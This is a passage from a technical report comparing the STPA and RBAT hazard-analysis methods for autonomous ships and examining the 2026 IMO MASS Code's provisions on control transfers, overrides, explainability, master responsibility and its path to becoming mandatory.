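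Something similar has happened to a remotely operated aircraft. In June 2018 a British military drone, Watchkeeper WK050, aborted a landing by itself and began to climb. A pilot in the ground control station thought it was running off the runway and cut the engine, and the aircraft crashed. Five people were in the station, including a second pilot and an instructor. Lynch, Banks and colleagues, in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, use the accident to argue that remote ship operators will need clearly defined roles and displays that support their decisions. They acknowledge that ships usually allow more time than aircraft, but cutting the engine made sense to the pilot because the pilot misread what the aircraft was doing, and taking the steering would make sense to the operator for the same reason.

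One requirement is that every station display which station the steering gear is actually following, and show "unknown" if that signal stops. Another is that the rudder keep its angle after a transfer until the new station gives an order. The *McCain*'s rudders centred when control of its steering moved to another station, which started the turn.

A third possible requirement is that nobody may take steering from a person without that person's agreement. This would prevent U3, but it would make U1 more likely if the officer were injured or had left the bridge. The design therefore needs an override that works without agreement. The override is a new control action, so the analyst has to return to step 3 and ask when using it would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas expect analysts to repeat steps in this way.

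STPA also covers correct orders that have no effect. The remote operator might press "take steering" just as the data link fails. If the button lights up when pressed, the operator will believe the transfer has worked. The light should come on only when the steering gear confirms the change.

### RBAT: one agent and a separate supervisor

STPA lists problems but does not rank them, which makes it harder for an authority to decide whether a ship is safe enough. EMSA was concerned that, without specific rules for autonomous ships, each country might judge them differently. It commissioned DNV, a Norway-based society that certifies ships, to develop the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT). The European Commission's 2023 draft *Union submission to the 107th session* proposed the tool to the IMO.

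*The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) begins by dividing a voyage into phases, operations and control actions. For example, "adjust heading" is one control action in navigating along a coast. The analyst assigns each action exactly one performing agent, either a person or software. If two agents seem to share an action, the analyst divides it further or names the agent that makes the decision.

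Each safeguard then gets a supervisor, which decides when to use it and must be independent of the performing agent. There are four categories of supervision:

| Category | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Active human | A person watches continuously and can intervene at any time |
| Passive human | A person stays available and responds to alerts |
| Software | A separate program watches and intervenes by itself |
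| None | Nobody watches |

To find failures, the analyst pairs each of eight guidewords, such as "not provided" and "stops too soon", with six kinds of cause. This gives 48 combinations for each function, though many are equivalent or harmless. Most of the guidewords resemble STPA's four types of unsafe control action. "Not followed/rejected" covers a working machine that does not carry out an order because of the state it is in, as happened with the *Manawanui*'s thrusters while the autopilot was on.

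### How RBAT ranks the same failure

RBAT combines the ship's exposure to dangerous conditions, the severity of the worst credible outcome, and the effectiveness of the safeguards. It does not estimate how often software will fail, because a design error can stay hidden until particular circumstances expose it.

This example returns to U5, with the navigation system as the performing agent. If the ship spends 30 minutes of an eight-hour coastal passage close to shoals, it is there for 6.25 per cent of the time, which counts as medium exposure (1 to 10 per cent). If a grounding could seriously injure several people, the outcome is "severe", the second-highest of five levels.

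The effectiveness rating depends mainly on how many independent safeguards would work regardless of what caused the failure. In the draft design, neither the remote operator nor the officer counts as an effective safeguard, because the operator is a passive supervisor and the alert has already stopped, while the officer has a misleading display.

| Design | Effective independent safeguards | Rating |
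|---|---|---|
| Draft | None | Low |
| With a separate monitor that stops the ship when nobody is steering | One | Medium |
| With the monitor and an off-track alarm that has its own position source and alerts the officer | Two | High |

The analyst combines this rating with the severity in a matrix for the relevant exposure level. A high risk is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce. The owner must reduce a medium risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but need not reduce a low one.

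The check for independence is RBAT's main strength. An alarm and a remote operator count as only one safeguard if the operator would notice the problem only because of the alarm. Kvinnesland and colleagues give an example in which a ship has no valid voyage plan. They name three safeguards but count only two, because one fault might disable both the first and the third. The resulting risk rating is medium.

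RBAT is less suited to finding the misunderstanding. Naming one performing agent makes the designers decide who should steer, but U5 arises when two agents have different ideas of who is steering. STPA examines those ideas directly. RBAT can also reveal the problem when the analyst asks whether a supervisor has misleading information, but only if somebody thinks to question the word "acknowledged".

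The two methods can also lead to different assessments of the same solution. The simplest remedy identified with STPA is to separate "acknowledge" from "take steering", which removes the cause of the scenario. This would not normally improve the RBAT rating, because the analyst still assumes that the navigation system could stop steering for some other reason. That assumption is sensibly cautious about software, but a company that only wanted a better rating might add an alarm and leave the confusing button in place. Using STPA to find the scenarios and RBAT to check the safeguards would avoid this.

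### How much credit a supervisor deserves

RBAT often gives active human supervision more credit than passive supervision, because someone who is watching might notice a failure that triggers no alert. This is generous, because people are poor at watching a screen where little changes. *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Frizell and Weir, 2024) shows how a design can create a monitoring job by accident. If a company automates two people's tasks and asks one remaining person to watch both systems, the staffing plan looks efficient, but there may be nobody who can step in effectively.

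Kvinnesland and colleagues partly address this by requiring the analyst to check that a supervisor has enough time, information and practice. They recommend a detailed study of the supervisor's task if this is in doubt. If one operator would have to supervise two ships entering port at the same time, the owner could stagger the arrivals or design safeguards that need only passive supervision. But RBAT does not model several ships directly, so the analyst has to notice the conflict.

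### Published analyses of autonomous ships

Researchers have applied STPA to autonomous ships for several years. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) cites several studies, including two from 2018 in which Krzysztof Wróbel and colleagues analysed a remotely controlled merchant ship and an autonomous one. In 2019, Osiris Valdez Banda and colleagues used a process based on STPA for two planned ferries in Turku, Finland. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022) applies a security version of STPA to a ship's ballast controls, which pump water between tanks to keep the ship stable, and compares it with two other security methods.

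The number of unsafe actions listed in such studies is a poor measure of how dangerous a ship is or how good the analysis was. Leveson and Thomas list six for one aircraft braking command, in a table they call partial, while the example above has eight for all of steering. Splitting "move the rudder" into port and starboard orders would add more without revealing a new danger. A better measure would be the number of findings that led to a design change.

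DNV tested RBAT on specific cases while developing it and found that the same safeguards appear in many scenarios. Kvinnesland and colleagues say a medium rating is quite typical because ships often have few independent safeguards. The analyst should then compare the scenario with the same failure on a conventionally crewed ship, and the risk may be acceptable if the two are equivalent. For much of an assessment, the decision may therefore depend more on this comparison than on the matrix.

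### Do the analyses find the right dangers?

Leveson and Thomas write in their STPA handbook that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, plus many more, at much lower cost. In some cases, they say, an accident had already happened that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause. This would be impressive evidence, but it comes from the method's developers, and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the details.

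More independent evidence is encouraging but limited. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme compared four methods on a hypothetical manual-handling job. STPA matched the most risks in a benchmark analysis and had the second-lowest rate of false alarms. But a different analyst applied each method, so differences in the analysts' skill may explain the results.

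Results vary between analysts. Hulme and Stanton, in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, had 30 experts use three methods for studying past accidents, including CAST, which shares STPA's theory. Agreement was only weak to moderate for all three, although different analysts agreed significantly more when using CAST. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested another method, Net-HARMS, and found that individuals performed poorly but their pooled results were significantly better. This is a good reason to have several people analyse a ship separately before they compare their lists.

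Those people should include operators. Hoem (2022), in *Risk Assessment in the Design phase of Maritime Autonomous Ships*, developed a method in which operators and designers work through scenarios together, and tried it on a prototype control-centre display for a city passenger ferry. An experienced operator might point out that people press "acknowledge" to stop a noise, which an engineer reading the specification could easily miss.

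STPA gives no probabilities, so it cannot show whether U3 or U5 should get more of a limited budget. The 2023 guide to STPA from VTT, a Finnish research centre, includes a way to prioritise the results. Hoem argues that accurate numerical estimates are not feasible for autonomous ships because there is little operating experience and the software is complex. RBAT's ratings avoid false precision, but they mostly count safeguards without measuring how reliable each one is. Two mediocre safeguards can therefore outrank one excellent one, unless the company has evidence that justifies extra credit for the better safeguard.

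The largest gap is in testing whether these analyses predict accidents. McCormack and colleagues compared their results with a benchmark analysis, and the Net-HARMS study used a benchmark produced by experts. Neither comparison shows whether the listed hazards later caused accidents. Analysing a past accident is not a fair test either, because anyone who has read about the *McCain* will think of an unnoticed transfer of steering. A company could provide better evidence by publishing its analysis before a ship enters service, recording every unexpected or failed transfer of control, and checking how many the analysis had listed.

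## The 2026 international code for autonomous ships

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), and it took effect on 1 July. The code is voluntary. Its provisions use "should", and each flag state, the country that registers a ship, decides whether to apply it. A company planning an autonomous cargo ship can now seek approval under the code. The approval process includes a hazard analysis, for which STPA and RBAT are among the suggested methods.

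The Code mostly sets goals rather than technical specifications. Part II contains principles for every maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), on matters such as who is responsible for it and how its software should behave. Part III covers particular functions, such as navigation and remote operation, and gives each a goal and requirements, often with "expected performances", which are more concrete ways to show that a design meets the requirements. A flag state can agree to waive chapters of Part III, depending on what the ship does.

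To get approval, a company describes how it will operate the ship, assesses the risks, and tests the systems and then the whole ship. Simulation can support full-scale tests but not replace them. The flag state certifies the ship. It also certifies a remote operations centre separately for each ship the centre operates.

### Ships inside and outside the Code

The Code applies to cargo ships under SOLAS and to their remote centres. It excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships, and other government ships on non-commercial service. The resolution invites governments to apply the Code, as far as practicable, to autonomous ships of less than 500 gross tons, which SOLAS generally leaves out.

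According to the preamble, a ship is a MASS only if it has autonomous or remotely operated technology that augments or replaces work the crew on board would otherwise do. Enhanced automation alone does not qualify a ship as a MASS.

This line is hard to draw because the Code's definition of an autonomous process also fits an ordinary autopilot. The Code defines a process as autonomous if it can determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions, and an autopilot does this with the rudder. Autopilots probably fall outside the Code because it applies only where the flag state considers existing rules impracticable or insufficient, and SOLAS already covers them.

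It is less clear whether the Code covers an AI assistant that advises a full bridge crew. The assistant arguably augments the officer's work, but a flag state may decide that existing rules are sufficient while an officer is on watch. Most AI navigation systems on merchant ships are assistants like this, so many may stay outside the Code.

### No fixed degrees of autonomy

The Code defines a MASS only as a ship that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree". It does not define the four degrees of autonomy that the IMO used in an earlier review of its rules. News reports often describe autonomous ships by their level of independence, sometimes in terms that resemble those four degrees. DredgeWire's *IMO adopts first global safety code for autonomous ships* (2026), for example, lists a range from automation with a crew on board, through remote control with or without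 a crew, to full autonomy.

The omission looks deliberate. IMO's *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group* (2023) records an agreement that a ship should have a human master whatever its "mode of operation or degree or level of autonomy". The adopted version keeps "mode of operation" but drops "degree or level of autonomy".

Instead of rating the ship, the company has to list its functions and identify who or what performs each one, who supervises it, and where they are. The Code calls each performer or supervisor an agent, which can be a person or software. Suppose an uncrewed cargo ship sails between two ports while a master and operators work ashore. Part of its record might look like this:

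| Voyage phase | Function | Performed by | Supervised by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | Following the route | Navigation system, on board | Remote operator, ashore |
| Open sea | Avoiding collisions | Navigation system, on board | Remote operator, ashore |
| Port approach | Following the route | Navigation system, on board | Remote operator, ashore |
| Port approach | Avoiding collisions | Remote operator, ashore | Separate warning software, on board |

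Assigning a single degree of autonomy to the whole ship would hide the change in autonomy near port. The Code also divides control into acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and carrying it out, much as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens did in 2000. A company could use this division to record, for example, that software assesses the risk of collision but a person decides whether to turn.

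### One master, on board or ashore

Under paragraph 8.7.3, every MASS should have a human master with the means to intervene when necessary. Paragraph 14.2.1 allows the master to work on the ship or in a remote operations centre. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any time. If anyone else is on board, the master should be too.

The rule about people on board addresses a concern that seafarers raised while the IMO was drafting the Code. In *MASS*, an article for the Nautical Institute, Elsayed argued that a ship carrying people needs a master and crew on board, because help may be far away and people who share a danger are more alert to it. Elsayed would have allowed exemptions near the coast, where rescuers could arrive quickly. The Code states no such exemption for the master, but it doesn't require a full crew on board.

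The rule also creates a problem for rescues. Under Chapter 21 of the Code, an uncrewed ship should be able to take people in distress on board and let them communicate with the remote centre. Read literally, the rule would require a master on board as soon as the ship had rescued someone. The drafters presumably did not intend this, and a mandatory version of the Code could fix it with a short exception.

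Under the code, when command passes to a remote centre, between centres or within one, the new master should have enough time to establish situation awareness before becoming responsible. This provision does not mention command passing from a centre back to the ship, such as when a master boards near port. Paragraph 8.7.4 partly fills the gap by requiring that crew members have ample time and enough information to take control.

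### Moving control between stations

A master can be responsible for a ship while another person or a program steers it, so the Code needs separate rules about the controls. Most of them are in paragraph 18.2.5, which covers transfers involving remote operation. Only one location should be able to control the ship at a time, both the ship and the remote centre should clearly show which location has control, and the ship should stay under control throughout the transfer.

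These rules are expected performances in the code's chapter on remote operations, so they might not apply to a transfer of control between two bridge consoles on an autonomous ship with no remote centre.

The Code's ban on control from two locations is best read as requiring one location for each function. A literal reading would also stop a remote operator from running the engines while an officer on board steers, yet other parts of the Code let people on board and ashore share a watch. If that reading is right, a display that shows only one control location is not enough. The crew of the *John S. McCain* could assign steering and each propeller shaft to different stations, so a ship like that would need to show which station controls each of the three.

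Under paragraph 16.5, anyone at a location that can control navigation should be able to override the autonomous or remote navigation system. The override should be simple, immediate and independent of that system. The Code defines an override as taking over functions under autonomous or remote operation, so an officer on board could override a remote operator, but the Code gives a remote operator no such override of the officer. The officer's override would help on the invented ship in the hazard analysis, where an operator ashore took the steering from an officer mid-turn. The Code does not specify which of two remote stations should have control if each tries to override the other.

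The invented ship's other failure began when a remote operator acknowledged an alert that either of two people could have handled. Under chapter 13, only the operator in charge of a task should be able to acknowledge its alerts, and other relevant stations should see that the alert has been acknowledged. The designers would have had to decide, before the alert sounded, who was in charge. The rule against losing control during a transfer would also have prohibited a design in which pressing "acknowledge" made the software stop steering.

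### What operators and investigators should be able to see

Paragraph 10.4 calls for software that is "transparent and explainable" throughout its use, including in how it makes decisions. The Code does not define "explainable". The paragraph's stated purpose is for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how its developers built it and how it operates. A company might try to satisfy this with training courses and technical files, even if its software showed the officer only an instruction to turn, with no reason for it.

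Paragraph 10.7, on controllability, is more useful to someone on watch. Under it, the operator should have accurate and unambiguous information during the voyage, timely indicators of what the system is doing, a way to check that its output is correct, and feedback on their own commands. The operator should also be able to take over quickly enough to minimise risk. A flag state that applied 10.4 and 10.7 together would have good grounds to reject an unexplained instruction.

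Under paragraph 9.10, a ship's systems should keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to restore a complete record of its operations, including automated decisions, and accident investigators should have access to it. All MASS also need a voyage data recorder, even though conventional cargo ships below a certain size do not.

This would remove much of the difficulty of investigating AI advice. But for a neural network, a list of the course changes it ordered would show very little about how it chose them. An investigator would want the sensor data and the exact software version, so that engineers could rerun the decision. The investigator would also need whatever explanation the operator saw, which the Code does not specifically mention. Copies ashore are also important, because data stored only on board can be lost with the ship, as may have happened with the survey vessel *X18*.

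### Applying the Code to earlier accidents

The Code would not have covered any of the six ships whose accidents this report has examined in detail. The table gives the reason for each ship and the provision that comes closest to addressing what went wrong.

| Ship | Why the Code would not have applied | Closest provision |
|---|---|---|
| *Royal Majesty* | Passenger ship | 8.3.2: a system should detect whether it is within its design limits |
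| *Crown Princess* | Passenger ship | 13.4.1: an alert when a critical system is about to exceed those limits |
| *Ovit* | Cargo ship with conventional automation | 16.4.1: a navigation system should not be able to use a route without the master's approval |
| *Seastreak Wall Street* | Passenger ferry | 10.7: indicators of task status and clear feedback |
| *John S. McCain* | Warship | 18.2.5: a clear display of where control is |
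| *Manawanui* | Naval ship | 10.7: indicators of task status and clear feedback |

Under the Code's most concrete provision, the master would have to approve the route and verify that it was correct before an autonomous navigation system could use it. This would have forced the *Ovit*'s master to check the route, but he might have done so poorly and approved it without finding the shoal.

The provisions on design limits work only if designers know what the limits are. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot could have been designed to operate only with a valid satellite position. But its manufacturer assumed that a failed receiver would send blank or frozen positions, and might have designed the autopilot to check only for those. The Code's approval process gives engineers a second chance to find such a mistake, because the test plan should consider "incorrect and unexpected inputs". An engineer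 who fed the autopilot dead-reckoned positions would have discovered that it accepted them.

The Code lists water depth among the conditions that may limit a ship's operation. The *Crown Princess*'s trackpilot could have warned the crew that the water was too shallow for their speed, but Kruger calculated the relevant thresholds only after the accident. The ship already had a simple, immediate override, and the second officer made the heel worse by using it. Paragraph 16.5 does not cover what happens after the takeover, so the Code's training requirements would have to protect the crew.

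In the Code, "mode of operation" refers to whether functions are autonomous or remotely operated, and whether anyone is on board. It does not cover the settings that misled the crews of the *Manawanui* and the ferry *Seastreak Wall Street*, such as the ferry's backup mode. No provision specifically requires a warning when someone moves a control that is inactive or works differently in the current mode. A flag state could interpret the paragraph on feedback as requiring one, but an explicit requirement would be better.

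The Code would also not have covered most of the small uncrewed vessels in recent accidents. The research vessel on Lake Erie and the US Navy's test boats belonged to the government, and *X18* was only 4.6 metres long. The resolution invites governments to apply the Code to a vessel like *X18* but does not require them to.

### Whether a learned system can be explainable

Read strictly, paragraph 10.4 would require a true account of how the software reached each decision. A planner that adds up separate penalties could probably provide one, but a neural network that turns sensor data directly into a rudder order probably could not.

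The legal scholar Neves da Luz proposes a looser, "functional" reading in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*. Under this reading, software can be explainable without anyone reconstructing every step of its calculation, as long as the operator can make an informed judgement about whether to rely on its output in the current conditions.

The Code's wording gives this reading some support. Paragraph 10.4 concerns what personnel understand, and the Code aims to be neutral between technologies and to avoid unintended barriers to new ones. Banning most learned navigation systems through one undefined word would fit poorly with those aims.

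But the functional reading needs a test, or a company could pass by supplying explanations that merely sound convincing. The company could show in a simulator that operators accept the system's good manoeuvres and reject its bad ones, including when a sensor gives false readings. Evidence that operators found the explanations clear would not be enough. The Code already requires remote operators to take part in validating the system in realistic scenarios, so the simulator test would be a modest addition.

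Learned systems that keep changing in service raise another difficulty. Major software modifications, including updates that could affect a system's stability, may require an additional survey. This requirement would be hard to apply to a network that adjusted itself after every voyage, so a company would probably have to freeze the network and submit each new version for review.

### Whether operators can always be ready

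Paragraph 8.7.2 states that the people responsible for operating a MASS should "always be able and prepared to take over" its autonomous functions, without risk to the outcome of the task. Friedman (2026) argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that such oversight seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship. In her view, the Code acknowledges the conflict without resolving it, which makes it questionable whether any function can be completely autonomous in practice.

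Friedman worked from an advance draft, but the adopted text has the same tension. It is not quite a contradiction, because software can avoid a fishing boat without human intervention, which is all the definition requires, while a person remains available in case it fails. Her related concern, that minimum manning rules require people on board, applies less to the adopted version, which allows remote operators to fill the required positions if they can do the work safely from shore.

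The more serious problem, as the research on takeovers suggests, is that nobody is always ready to take over. No takeover is completely risk-free either. If flag states enforced 8.7.2 literally, an officer could not sleep while the automation kept watch, even if the automation could keep the ship safe for an hour and wake the officer in good time.

Paragraph 8.7.4 requires that the person taking over have ample time and sufficient information, which is close to the principle behind constrained autonomy. This suggests a better interpretation of "always prepared", which could mean prepared within a stated time. The Code gives no figure for that time, which is reasonable given how much ships differ. But a company should have to state one, justify it with evidence from its slowest operators, and show that the ship can reach a fallback state if nobody responds.

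### One master for several ships

The IMO's joint working group agreed in 2023 that one master could be responsible for several autonomous ships at once "under certain conditions", and left its parent committees to work them out. The adopted Code contains no such conditions. It limits each ship to one master at a time but does not specify how many ships a master may be responsible for.

Other provisions assume that a remote centre may operate several ships. Each ship needs its own minimum crewing document, and the centre needs an overall watchkeeping plan approved by every flag state involved. Operators' displays should sort alerts by ship and let someone pass one ship's alerts to another station. If a centre approved for one ship adds a second, the flag state may need to review its original approval.

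These provisions would help a centre divide work among its operators, but the master has less room to delegate. The master should receive alerts at all times, and a master of three ships could receive them from all three at once. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026) records that the committee saw no need at this stage for separate provisions on delegating a master's duties. Operators could still act on two of the ships while the master dealt with the third, but the master would be responsible for decisions he or she had no time to consider.

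Because the master must be physically present on a ship with people on board, shared command would in practice be limited to ships with nobody on board. Until someone shows that one person can handle emergencies on several ships at once, flag states have good reason to require a separate master for each ship near ports and in heavy traffic.

### Responsibility without the means to act

Neves da Luz argues that the main danger is a "capability gap", in which a person is responsible for a ship but lacks the information, time, authority or means to control it. A remote master may have a clear legal title but still depend on a company's procedures, a supplier's software, a data link and a flag state's approval, and the title does not ensure that any of these works.

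The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a flag state to exercise effective control over its ships (Article 94) and to make their masters help people in danger at sea (Article 98). A master ashore cannot give this help if the ship has no equipment for getting a person out of the water. The Code addresses this by requiring rescue plans for each ship and equipment that works without a crew, but it does not determine who is legally liable when something goes wrong.

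The Code partly addresses the capability gap by stating that remote operators should not receive any task they cannot carry out safely and effectively from the centre. If flag states enforced this, they could stop a company from making an operator responsible for spotting small boats that the ship's cameras cannot detect.

The gap between the master's responsibility and control is hardest to close when the data link fails. The master remains responsible for safe operation "at all times" but cannot intervene until the link returns. The ship should enter a fallback state if necessary. The master can fairly be held responsible for earlier decisions, such as sending the ship into an area with poor coverage, but much less fairly for what the software does during the outage. The Code would be clearer if it separated responsibility for preparing the ship from responsibility for each action the ship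 takes.

### What governments, seafarers and industry want

Governments generally supported adopting the Code, but IMO's record of the meeting shows several reservations. One state wanted the preamble to emphasise liability for more autonomous ships, possibly including strict liability, which does not depend on fault. It also reserved the right to regulate these ships' entry into its waters. Other delegations pointed out that many developing countries lack the technical expertise to oversee such ships.

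The Cook Islands objected that the draft gave too little attention to the human element. It asked how the IMO would help seafarers, particularly those from developing countries, move into other work. The Code regulates the qualifications of people who operate ships from shore but has no provisions to help seafarers who lose their jobs.

Another delegation doubted there was enough experience to treat a remote centre as an extension of the bridge for watchkeeping. The final text leaves this decision to each flag state. The committee also postponed a Saudi proposal to include human-automation interaction in the Code. Parts of the Code already deal with it, but postponing a fuller treatment is a significant omission, given how many accidents began with a crew misunderstanding equipment that was working properly.

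Companies that build, certify and operate these ships mostly want more detail. *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships) (Revision 4)*, a position paper from IACS, the association of societies that certify ships, describes the lack of clear requirements as the main obstacle to developing autonomous ships. IACS reviewed its technical rules in 2017 and found 191 that required a human presence on board. It supports the Code and is preparing recommendations on risk assessment and communications.

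Liam Talbot, an engineer writing in IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, thinks that setting goals was sensible because the technology is changing quickly and the ships vary widely. Proving that a particular ship meets those goals is difficult. For example, a company has to define the weather in which its system can operate, show that the system can detect when it is approaching that limit, and provide evidence that the fallback state is safe. Talbot warns that the industry could fragment if every supplier and regulator handles these requirements differently.

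IACS and Talbot are right that the Code leaves much undecided, but detailed rules written too early could be wrong. Flag states could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the evidence they accept, so that the next company does not have to guess what "ample time" or "explainable" means.

### From a voluntary code to a mandatory one

The IMO plans an "experience-building phase", in which countries use the voluntary Code and report what they learn. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives the timetable:

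| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | The Maritime Safety Committee's 112th session works on a framework for the experience-building phase |
| 2028 | Work begins on the mandatory code and a new SOLAS chapter |
| By 1 July 2030 | The IMO adopts the mandatory code |
| 1 January 2032 | The mandatory code enters into force |

In May 2026 several delegations called the schedule unrealistic and suggested that the mandatory code take effect in 2036 instead. The working group kept the 2030 target for adoption but accepted that it might have to change. The group had already run out of time to draft the framework for the experience-building phase, so that task passed to the December session. As of 5 December 2026, no result from that session appeared to be public.

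Governments and industry also disagree about how strictly to keep to deadlines. One Sea, an industry association for autonomous shipping, asked for strict deadlines, standard data collection and a search for barriers to new technology. Some delegations argued that the quality of the rules should come before meeting the 2030 target. A delay would allow time to gather more evidence, but it would also prolong the period in which each country can apply the Code differently or ignore it.

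The evidence will be useful only if countries report the right information. Neves da Luz recommends testing transfers of command, poor data links, alerts from several ships at once and attempts to override a system under time pressure. Near misses and failed interventions may reveal more than voyages without accidents. The committee intends to create a standard reporting form and a specification for a shared database. The form should record when the system requested human help, when a person gained control and when the ship responded, so that failed takeovers can be identified. It should also include hazards that a person noticed before the system detected them.
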